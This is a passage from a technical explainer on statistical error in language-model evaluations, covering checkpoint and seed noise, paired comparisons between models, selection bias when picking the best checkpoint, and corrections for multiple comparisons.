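The objection holds for claims about the eval as specified, such as "this checkpoint scores 70% with this prompt, parser and judge". It also holds for a company that will deploy a model with the same scaffold it used in testing, which is why Hardy and colleagues found such high reliability for complete systems. It partly holds for comparisons between checkpoints tested with identical settings, because a shift that affects both equally cancels out. The shift doesn't cancel out if the settings favor one checkpoint, as when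 the later one has learned the answer format the parser expects.

If the claim is that the checkpoint can answer questions of this kind, or that an expert would accept its answers, the wording and the judge are incidental, so the bar should include the error they cause. The same is true when a developer compares a score with one another company obtained using a different scaffold.

Even for the narrow claim, the evaluator has to fix the settings before seeing the scores. If someone tries ten wordings and reports the best result, that score is expected to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average across wordings, or 3 points if the standard deviation is 2 points. Messing points to similar selection among models. Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and published only the highest-scoring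 one.

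## Would a nearby checkpoint or a repeated training run score the same?

The developers could cite the step-40,000 checkpoint's 70% as evidence that this checkpoint scores about 70%, that their training run has reached about 70% by this stage, or that their training recipe gives about 70% after 40,000 steps. The usual error bar of ±4.0 points fits only the claim about the checkpoint, because it doesn't cover differences between neighboring checkpoints or between training runs.

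### Three claims, three error bars

Suppose the developers test several neighboring checkpoints and several repeated training runs on the same 500 questions. The neighboring checkpoints' scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The scores of the repeated training runs at step 40,000 have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Both include prediction noise, which the usual bar already covers, so the developers have to subtract it before they add anything:

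1. The usual standard error of 2.05 points has a square of 4.2, and prediction noise accounts for 2.1 of that.
2. The neighboring checkpoints' scores have a variance of 1.8², or 3.2. Subtracting 2.1 leaves 1.1 for the movement of the weights.
3. Adding 1.1 to 4.2 gives 5.3. The standard error is 2.3 points and the half-width is 4.5.
4. The repeated training runs have a variance of 2.5², or 6.25. The same steps give a standard error of 2.9 points and a half-width of 5.7.

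| Claim | What else could have varied | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint scores about 70% | Nothing | ±4.0 points |
| This training run scores about 70% around step 40,000 | The exact step | ±4.5 |
| This recipe gives about 70% after 40,000 steps | The random seed | ±5.7 |

The two wider bars are slightly too wide. Some of the variance they add comes from questions that one checkpoint happens to get right and its neighbor gets wrong, and the usual bar already accounts for part of that. The spread between training runs includes the variation between checkpoints, so adding it separately would count it twice.

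### What a training curve leaves out

Wang argues that the jitter in a chart of scores against training steps leaves out data noise, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to be easy for this model, the whole curve is too high, and its shape doesn't show this. In theory, a model that answers deterministically and has stopped changing would produce a flat curve, even on an eval of ten questions.

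If the developers average ten neighboring checkpoints and compute a standard error only from the variation between their scores, the error bar's half-width is 1.1 points. Including data noise increases it to 3.1 points.

The jitter is more useful for comparing two curves, because both models answer the same questions and much of the data noise cancels out. Wang examined two training runs that branched from one checkpoint and were scored on SWE-bench Verified, the coding eval, during training. In the difference between their scores, data noise was about a sixth as large as prediction noise, so the jitter gives nearly the right error bar for that difference. It is still a poor guide to how either model would do on other coding tasks.

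### Measuring checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training for 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC-Challenge covered a range of 1.7 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. ARC-Challenge has fewer than 1,200 questions, so the usual 95% interval for a score of 40% is about ±2.8 points. The choice of questions therefore affects the score on this eval far more than which of these checkpoints is tested.

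That is not true of every eval, and adding questions doesn't reliably reduce the noise between checkpoints. AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, had the most checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise of six evals in one of their comparisons. A sample of 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a simpler science test, had less. A change in the weights can shift the answers to many questions at once, and averaging over more questions doesn't cancel that kind of shift.

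Repeating a training run is expensive, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper substitute. They trained 20 models of this size, varying the random starting weights in ten and the order of the training data in the other ten. They then compared the spread of the last checkpoints' scores with three costlier measures of noise, across a range of benchmarks:

| Costlier measure | R² with the spread of the last checkpoints |
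|---|---|
| Spread between runs with different starting weights | 0.82 |
| Spread between runs with different data orders | 0.86 |
| Movement between checkpoints over the whole training run | 0.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Heineman and colleagues conclude that the spread of the last checkpoints' scores is a good enough substitute for the other kinds of noise. That is true for deciding which benchmarks are noisy, but a high R² across benchmarks doesn't mean that the two kinds of noise being compared are the same size. If seed noise were twice the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise on every benchmark, R² would still be 1. A developer who needs an error bar in points for a recipe therefore can't get it from one training curve.

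Even the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise takes a fair number of checkpoints to estimate. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets from 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often a subset's standard deviation came within 20% of the value for all 30. Subsets of five did so less than half the time on most benchmarks, and subsets of 20 did so at least 95% of the time on most. The figure for 20 is too optimistic because each subset contains two-thirds of the checkpoints it is compared with. For 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the chance of coming within 20% of the true standard deviation is about 78%.

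### The signal-to-noise ratio

Whether half a point of noise matters depends on how far apart the models are. Heineman and colleagues therefore divide one by the other:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/mean score, over models trained with similar amounts of compute

noise = standard deviation/mean, over the last checkpoints of one training run

signal-to-noise ratio = signal/noise

In one of their comparisons, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had nearly equal signal, 0.056 and 0.054, but the noise was 0.01 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU. The signal-to-noise ratios were therefore about 6 and 14, so a gap between two models on MMLU was less likely to be due to when training happened to stop.

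They tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio is useful by comparing models trained on 25 different datasets. Developers often train small models on each candidate dataset and assume that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of datasets for which this assumption holds. The ratio predicted decision accuracy with an R² of 0.63, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone.

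The ratio has the gap Wang describes, because its noise comes from checkpoints that all answered the same questions. A small eval can therefore have a high ratio and still rank the models differently than a fresh set of questions would. Heineman and colleagues make the opposite complaint about the usual error bar, which is narrow on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, even though scores move a lot between checkpoints. Both complaints are right, and an evaluator who wants to generalize over questions and training steps needs to account for both kinds of noise.

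### Scoring in bits per byte

Part of the jitter comes from scoring answers as right or wrong. A small change in the weights can switch an answer between right and wrong, and a large improvement in the model's probabilities may not change any answers.

To compute a bits-per-byte score, the evaluator takes the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct answer, converts it to bits (the negative logarithm to base 2) and divides by the length of the text in bytes. Suppose the correct answer is "72", which is two bytes long. If a checkpoint gives it a probability of 1/64, that converts to 6 bits, or 3 bits per byte. If a later checkpoint gives it 1/16, the score improves to 2 bits per byte, although both checkpoints would usually answer wrongly.

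For small models, the switch raised the signal-to-noise ratio on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 1.2 to 7.0, and decision accuracy from 46% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so these models' ordinary GSM8K scores were no better than guessing for choosing a dataset. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks.

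A few benchmarks got worse, including the reading test DROP, whose ratio fell from 11.5 to 9.9. A score in bits per byte can show that training is making the right answer more likely, but a user who wants to know how often the checkpoint solves a math problem still needs the noisier success rate.

### Averaging over checkpoints

Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise also shrinks when developers average the scores of several checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues used the mean score of the last five checkpoints instead of the final checkpoint's score. With bits-per-byte scoring, decision accuracy for the average of all 30 tasks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, or about seven more correct choices among the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets. With the benchmarks' ordinary scoring rules, it rose much more, from 62.2% to 77.3%. On single benchmarks the effect was usually small and sometimes negative.

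In the running example, averaging five neighboring checkpoints would narrow the error bar for this training run around step 40,000 from ±4.5 to ±3.2 points, if their scores fluctuate independently. Averaging also reduces prediction noise, because each checkpoint generates new answers, but data noise keeps the bar above ±2.8 points.

The average estimates the model's level at the middle of the window. If the model gains half a point from each checkpoint to the next, the mean of the latest five is a full point below the current level. This gap hardly matters late in training, when scores have leveled off, but it can matter early on.

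### Merging weights before the eval

Some developers average the weights of several checkpoints instead of their scores, then test the merged model once. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason for this. It treats each checkpoint's weights as an ideal set of weights plus random noise. If the noise in N checkpoints is independent, averaging the weights divides the variance of the noise by N.

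Kendall's rank correlation between score and training time can show whether merging checkpoints gives smoother curves. It is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and around 0 if there is no trend. Merging four checkpoints at a time raised the correlation on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On RACE it rose from 0.24 to 0.75. The exception was MMLU, where it fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

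The argument about variance applies to weights, though, and a score isn't proportional to the weights. Merging produces a new model, often a better one. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary ones while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was constant. The gap mostly disappeared once the learning rate came down near the end of training. Part of the gap may be due to selection, because the developers merged over three different window lengths and plotted the best result at each point. Still, treating a merged score as a smoothed version of the ordinary checkpoint's score would give an estimate a few points too high for much of that training run.

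Merged scores are easiest to interpret when the developers intend to release a merged model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart, so testing that average gives the score of the model people will use. But merging isn't always worthwhile. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that merging checkpoints to reduce noise brought small losses on English benchmarks alongside the gains. The developers kept an ordinary checkpoint.

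Merging doesn't change how to calculate the usual error bar, since the merged model takes the eval like any other checkpoint.

### Repeating a whole training run

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model ten times. The runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They saved 21 checkpoints from each run and tested all 210 on 13 benchmarks.

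They report that seed noise is generally well below the 95% confidence interval. But their table sets the standard deviation across seeds beside the half-width of an interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. Multiplying the seed standard deviation by 1.96 puts the two in the same units:

| Benchmark | Questions | Seed standard deviation | Seed noise, 95% half-width | Usual 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
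| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 points | ±0.4 points | ±0.9 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | ±1.6 | ±2.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | ±0.8 | ±0.9 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | ±1.2 | ±1.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | ±1.7 | ±1.1 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | ±1.1 | ±0.7 |

Seed noise now exceeds the usual bar on three of these six benchmarks and on two others tested, MATH and TriviaQA. The usual bar alone would be much too narrow for a claim about the recipe on all five.

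The MMLU result is odd because MMLU has the most questions. If the seed affected every question separately, its effects would mostly cancel out over 14,042 questions, and the seed standard deviation could not exceed the usual standard error. That limit is about 0.37 points here, but the measured value is 0.57, so the seed must have moved many answers in the same direction. Wang warns that a training seed, unlike the randomness in sampling answers, doesn't act independently on each question. When Wang compared training runs that differed only in their seeds, significant differences were more common than expected by chance on Natural Questions and less common on HellaSwag.

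These models were also still guessing on MMLU, averaging 25.9% when random guessing gives 25%. In the standard format, the model has to pick the letter A, B, C or D. Madaan and colleagues also tried a cloze format, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts. The average score rose to 37.5%, the seed standard deviation fell to 0.22 points, and the rank correlation with training time went from 0.09 to 0.95. The models had probably learned some of the facts but not yet how to use the letters, so the seed mostly determined which letters each model favored. In a larger model, scores in the standard format overtook cloze scores after about 800 billion tokens of training.

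Other work on pretraining mostly finds modest seed noise, with occasional exceptions. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of small models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and the runs developed in very similar ways apart from a few outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies the benefit of first training a model on artificial strings of brackets. Three seeds gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the benefit was between 1.7 and 1.9 points with every seed. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 across the same seeds, so a single seed could have suggested either a small harm or a small gain.

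### When one run in three goes wrong

Fine-tuning can be much less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing datasets and training schedules, they retrained one configuration with different seeds and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 questions, without random sampling of answers. Runs with three different seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

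They had been quoting a sampling error of ±3.4 points, which is probably a 95% half-width, since a standard error that large would be implausible for 1,000 questions. The scores from the three seeds have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which gives a 95% half-width of ±8.6 for seed noise. The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

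But three runs determine a standard deviation very poorly. For normally distributed scores from M training runs with a measured standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

s × √((M − 1)/χ²(high)) to s × √((M − 1)/χ²(low))

where the two χ² values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of a chi-square distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs these are 7.38 and 0.0506. With s = 4.4, the interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. As half-widths, these limits are ±4.5 and ±54 points, so the seed noise could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16 times the quoted sampling error.

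More runs help quickly at first. This is what a measured standard deviation of 2 points would mean:

| Training runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | 95% half-width for the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 points | ±5.0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 | ±2.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 | ±1.4 |
| 20 | 1.5 to 2.9 | ±0.9 |

The last column uses Student's t distribution, which replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. The resulting interval covers seed noise on a fixed set of questions but not data noise. For the Greek model, the mean of the three runs is 73.8%, with a half-width of 10.9 points.

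Even this calculation assumes a bell curve, and the three scores don't look like one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that training occasionally fails, leaving about one run in three some eight points lower. The low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and it scored about 20 points lower on logic questions. If they are right, a standard deviation is the wrong summary, and the useful number is how often training fails. One failure in three runs is too little data to estimate that rate well, since the Clopper–Pearson interval extends from 0.8% to 91%.

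The seed affected some measurements more than others. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning had typical lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words. A training recipe that is reliable for one purpose can therefore be unreliable for another.

### Seed noise in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives rewards for good ones and learns from the result. Chance affects which answers it tries, and so what it learns from. Reports from 2026 disagree widely about how much this matters:

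| Work | What differed between the training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *MLToolBench* | Task order and sampled attempts, three seeds | 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Random seed, three runs per setting | Standard deviation of 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters, about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Length of training or learning rate, three runs | Averages of 20.2% to 21.8% on one group of benchmarks, 26.5% to 28.5% on another |
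| *Teach it to stop, not just to click* | Random seed, five runs | Scores from 0.00 to 0.86 |

*MLToolBench* (2026) is about agents for machine learning work, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) is about models that write code. Their results aren't reassuring, because three runs are too few to establish a standard deviation. The three *MLToolBench* scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 points, but by the calculation above the true value could be as high as 6.3.

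Some of this spread comes from the evaluation rather than from seed noise. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues tested one of their three checkpoints twice on every benchmark. Its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. They conclude that most of the variation on single benchmarks came from the evaluation, not the training. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points from retesting the same math model with new sampling seeds, and 0.3 points across three separate training runs. Prediction noise alone could produce a spread of 0.3 points, so the three runs put no useful lower limit on the seed noise.

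*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents, is at the other extreme. An earlier draft drew a conclusion from a single training run that scored 0 out of 14. Repeating the same training with five seeds gave scores from 0.00 to 0.86. With a standard deviation of about 0.3, as in these experiments, a method that truly adds 7.7 points would look harmful in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons.

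A developer therefore can't take a typical figure for seed noise from someone else's paper and add it to an error bar. The only direct way to measure seed noise is to repeat the training, and for large models developers can usually afford to repeat only the last stage. All three *MLToolBench* runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so their spread doesn't include any effect of chance in the pretraining and fine-tuning that produced it. Similarly, if the developers in the running example restarted training from step 35,000 with five new seeds, the spread would measure the effect of chance in the last 5,000 steps but not in the first 35,000, which all five runs would share.

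## How can one tell whether two checkpoints differ?

The step-40,000 checkpoint scored 70% on the 500 questions. Suppose a later checkpoint, from step 45,000, scores 73% on the same questions. Their 95% intervals run from 66% to 74% and from 69% to 77%, so the error bars overlap by about five points. This overlap doesn't show that the difference is just noise. The strength of the evidence for a real difference depends on how often the two checkpoints get different results on the same question, which neither error bar shows.

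### What overlapping bars can and can't show

If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, their chance errors would be independent and the variances would add. The difference would have a standard error of √(2.05² + 1.99²), or 2.9 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives the z-score, here 1.05. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance produces such a result in only 5% of comparisons between equally good models. The difference here is not significant by that standard.

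Checking whether 95% error bars overlap is a poor test even for independent scores, because requiring the bars to separate is much stricter than testing at the 5% level. Two bars of equal length just touch when the scores are 2 × 1.96 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of one score, so the z-score at that point is 2.77. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about once in 180 comparisons.

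If two checkpoints' 95% bars don't overlap, the difference between their scores is significant, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. This assumes that the bars include the right kinds of noise and that nobody picked the pair because its gap was large.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used overlap between intervals to judge which of 39 models they could tell apart on *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. On question answering, the best model's interval overlapped with those of 15 others, and only 2 of the 38 pairs of neighbors in the ranking had separate intervals. All the models answered the same questions, so comparing their answers directly might well have separated more of them.

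### Counting the disagreements

When two checkpoints answer the same questions, the developers can subtract one score from the other on every question. The result is +1 if only the later checkpoint is right, −1 if only the earlier one is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the later checkpoint alone is right on 30 questions and the earlier one alone on 15:

1. The mean difference is (30 − 15)/500 = 0.03, or 3 points.
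2. The squared differences are 1 on the 45 disagreements and 0 elsewhere, so their mean is 45/500 = 0.09.
3. The variance is therefore 0.09 − 0.03², or 0.0891.
4. The standard error is √(0.0891/500) = 0.0133, or 1.3 points.

The z-score is now 2.25. The same two scores could also come from 125 disagreements, split 70 to 55, and then the difference would not be significant:

| Comparison of 70% and 73% | Standard error of the difference | z-score | 95% interval |
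|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 2.9 points | 1.05 | −2.6 to 8.6 |
| 45 disagreements, 30 to 15 | 1.3 | 2.25 | 0.4 to 5.6 |
| 125 disagreements, 70 to 55 | 2.2 | 1.34 | −1.4 to 7.4 |

If the checkpoints' answers were unrelated, the two checkpoints would disagree on about 204 of the 500 questions. The further the real count is below that, the more the paired calculation narrows the error bar on the difference between their scores.

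z is approximately (W − L)/√(W + L), where W is the number of wins and L the number of losses. With 30 wins and 15 losses, z is about 2.24. Wang shows that this formula is also the large-sample form of the sign test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss between two equally good models, and that a bootstrap over questions gives the same answer.

With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, as in McNemar's exact test. If the two models are equally good, the chance that 45 disagreements split at least as unevenly as 30 to 15 is 3.6%. This chance is called the p-value. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 tasks on which one method wins 8 and loses 1. The normal formula gives a z-score of 2.7 and a p-value of 0.6%, while the exact test on the nine disagreements gives 3.9%.

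Clustered questions are still a problem after pairing. A passage's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both checkpoints, so differences within a passage may be less correlated than the scores were. But even a correlation of 0.1, with five questions per passage, would give a design effect of 1.4, raising the standard error from 1.34 to 1.58 points and lowering the z-score from 2.25 to 1.90. Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula, which adds up the products of the differences within each passage.

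### Why correlation shortens the bar

For scores of any kind, including partial credit, the general formula for the variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. In terms of standard errors and the correlation ρ between the two lists of scores, this becomes

SE²(A − B) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B)

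A reader can use this version without the individual scores if the developers publish the correlation. In the running example, 45 disagreements correspond to a correlation of 0.78 and 125 to 0.39. If the two standard errors are equal, the formula simplifies to SE × √(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error equals that of one model's score, and at 0.875 it is half as large.

Miller recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever a report compares models, and illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on MATH, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought scores about 3 points higher on both HumanEval, a coding eval, and MGSM, but the 95% intervals for both leads include zero, so only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant.

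The covariance comes entirely from differences in question difficulty, because two models' luck on a given question is independent. Pairing therefore reduces data noise but does not change prediction noise. When the developers ran the step-40,000 checkpoint twice, 105 questions changed between right and wrong. Comparing it with a similar checkpoint, using one run of each, would probably produce at least as many disagreements, so 125 is more realistic than 45. As few as 45 would be plausible if both checkpoints answered nearly deterministically.

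### What Wang measured

Wang's comparisons of model pairs also showed that, for most evals, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. For a checkpoint that scores 70% on 500 questions, the standard error of a difference is then about 2.05 points, so a difference between single runs has to reach about 4 points to be significant.

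The rule lets a reader judge a published comparison that gives no information about disagreements, but it has exceptions. When models are close to random guessing on a multiple-choice eval such as MMLU, as early checkpoints often are, their answers are nearly unrelated, and the standard error of the difference is closer to √2 times that of one score. The rule also overestimates the standard error of the difference for closely related models whose answers barely vary from run to run.

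Averaging several answers per question reduces the prediction noise that pairing leaves behind. Wang shows the combined effect on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, for models that score around 50%:

| Method | Smallest observed difference that is significant |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 |

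Each method alone helps only modestly because it leaves the other source of noise in place. Wang notes that the Llama 3 report gives unpaired intervals with half-widths of around 7 points, so a difference must reach about 10 points to be significant by that method, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

The developers in the running example could do the same. If each checkpoint has a prediction variance of 0.105 in the case with 125 disagreements, only 0.039 of the total variance of 0.249 is data variance. Averaging five runs of each checkpoint would reduce the standard error of the difference from 2.2 to 1.3 points. If the gap stayed at 3 points, the z-score would rise from 1.34 to 2.36.

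Wang compared the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that branched from the same checkpoint. One run's curve was above the other's at every step, but an unpaired bootstrap found no meaningful difference. The paired version gave a z-score of 1.7, which rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results on each question over five consecutive checkpoints. The measured data noise was about a sixth as large as the prediction noise, so averaging five results should reduce the standard error to 47% of its original size and raise the z-score to about 3.6, close to the 3.5 observed.

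Because of seed noise, this result applies only to these two training runs, not to their recipes.

### When a higher average isn't better

Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments but warns that the average isn't always what matters. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. The second is far better on average. But if users can ask each question many times and take the most common answer, both models' accuracy approaches 100%, because each gives the right answer more than half the time.

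Reliably checking answers can even reverse two models' ranking. One of Wang's hypothetical models has a 10% chance of solving each question. The other always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, so its average score is higher, 50% to 10%. If software can verify each answer, as it can for formal proofs, the first model can keep trying until it succeeds and eventually solve every question, while the second stays at 50%. Training that makes a checkpoint's answers more consistent could produce this kind of trade-off.

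Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. With enough answers per question, a model with a 61% chance of getting each question right will score significantly higher than one with a 60% chance, and the same would be true if the gap were a hundredth of a point. If each model answers 100 questions only once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 points. The developers therefore need to decide separately how large a difference is worth having.

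### The best of ten checkpoints

So far we have assumed that the developers chose the two checkpoints before seeing their scores. In practice, they often test many checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score, which probably overstates that checkpoint's true performance. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the same problem for decisions in general, where the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate was too high.

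If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints scores on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, as with the best of ten prompt wordings. This standard deviation covers only the noise the checkpoints don't share, because noise that raises all ten scores equally doesn't affect which one is highest. It is 1.8 points for the neighboring checkpoints in the running example, so if ten of them are equally good, the highest-scoring one will look on average about 2.8 points better than it is.

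Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, also work out what happens when the candidates truly differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation s and the unshared noise has a standard deviation e, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

s²/(s² + e²)

If the true scores of ten checkpoints had a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the top scorer would lead the average by about 3.2 points, but only about 0.7 of that would be real. Picking the top scorer is still better than picking at random, but it is a mistake to report its score as an estimate of how good it is.

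Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small selection set. With 16 questions in the set, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The experiment compared prompts rather than checkpoints and reused the same questions over many rounds, so these figures don't apply directly to a choice among ten checkpoints.

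While training a search agent, Verma (2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*) chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The best one scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and neighboring checkpoints changed places in the ranking, but the version of the training method that had looked best remained the best of its family.

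The two falls, of 11 and 7 points, are only 1.4 and 0.8 standard errors of a 36-question score, so choosing the best of a handful of checkpoints could easily explain them. But in a second set of results in Verma's records, on 500 questions per dataset, the same model averaged 23.1% instead of 30.8%. Verma hasn't established why, but lists differences in answer extraction, the tool description and the data as possible causes. Similar differences could explain some of the original drop.

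### Choose on one set, report on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another. The developers could choose a checkpoint using 250 of the 500 questions and test it on the other 250. The error bar would widen from ±4.0 to about ±5.7 points, and they would choose less accurately, but luck on the selection questions would no longer bias the reported score upward. To report an improvement over an older checkpoint, they should test that checkpoint on the second 250 questions too.

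*PragReST* (2026), a paper on training models to understand implied meaning, describes a careful way to choose a checkpoint. The developers saved a checkpoint at every training step, tested all of a given model's checkpoints on the same selection set of 100 examples per category, and picked the one with the highest accuracy. They kept this set separate from both the training data and the four benchmarks on which they reported results.

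A fresh set of questions removes the bias but not the ordinary noise. Hu and Tang tested starting and final instructions on 64 questions that their loops had never used. The estimated gains were right on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Public leaderboards usually have no second set. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, instead estimate the bias by resampling. They applied their method to 173 systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

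1. Draw a bootstrap sample of only 268 tasks.
2. Rank all the systems on these tasks.
3. Record how much higher the winner scores on this sample than on the full 500 tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the results and multiply by √(268/500), because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.

Xu and colleagues drew fewer than 500 tasks because the ordinary bootstrap can fail when the leaders are nearly tied. Subtracting the estimated bias of 0.9 points lowered the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. To check the method, they ranked systems on half the tasks of 14 benchmarks and scored them on the other half. The top score's average error was 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it.

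The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a claim to a new record needs a larger margin. That is sensible advice on a leaderboard with a constant stream of entries, but selection bias can also work against a new model. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) considers a developer who has already picked the highest scorer and then compares it with one new version on the same questions. The old model's score is probably inflated by luck, which makes it harder for the new version to beat. For right-or-wrong scores on independent questions, the paper proves that reusing the questions in this way doesn't raise the rate of false upgrades above the intended level. The proof requires the developer to choose the new version without looking at the scores, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the developer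 tries twenty new versions and reports the best.

### Many comparisons at once

Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and the developers test every pair at the 5% level, they should expect two or three significant differences by chance.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding across several tests. The developers sort the p-values, multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, and stop at the first result above 5%. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compares four pairs of models on 546 patient descriptions. In one pair, the first model was right and the second wrong on 51 descriptions, and the reverse happened on 22. The p-value was 0.1%, which becomes 0.4% after multiplying by four. Gemini beat Grok on 17 descriptions and lost on 6. The p-value of 3.5% would have been significant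 if this were the only test, but multiplying by three gives 10.4%.

The 30-to-15 result has a p-value of 3.6%. That is good evidence that the two checkpoints differ if the developers planned to compare them, but weak evidence if they noticed this pair among 45 pairs.

The same tests can produce a confidence interval for a model's rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, count how many competitors are significantly better and how many significantly worse. Suppose two of the other nine checkpoints are significantly better than the step-40,000 checkpoint and three are significantly worse. Its rank is then between third and seventh.

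These intervals depend on what the developers treat as a random draw. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as independent, every model had a clear rank. Assuming independence here is the same error as pooling repeated answers to the same question. When they averaged within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample, several intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth.

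The wider intervals are right for predicting which model will do better on subjects outside MMLU, but probably too wide for new questions on the same 57 subjects.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes marginal confidence sets, which cover one model's rank, from simultaneous confidence sets, which cover the whole ranking. A marginal set suits a developer who chose one checkpoint in advance and wants to know its rank. Someone who looks through the ranking for surprises needs simultaneous sets, which are usually wider because they have to allow for errors anywhere in the list.

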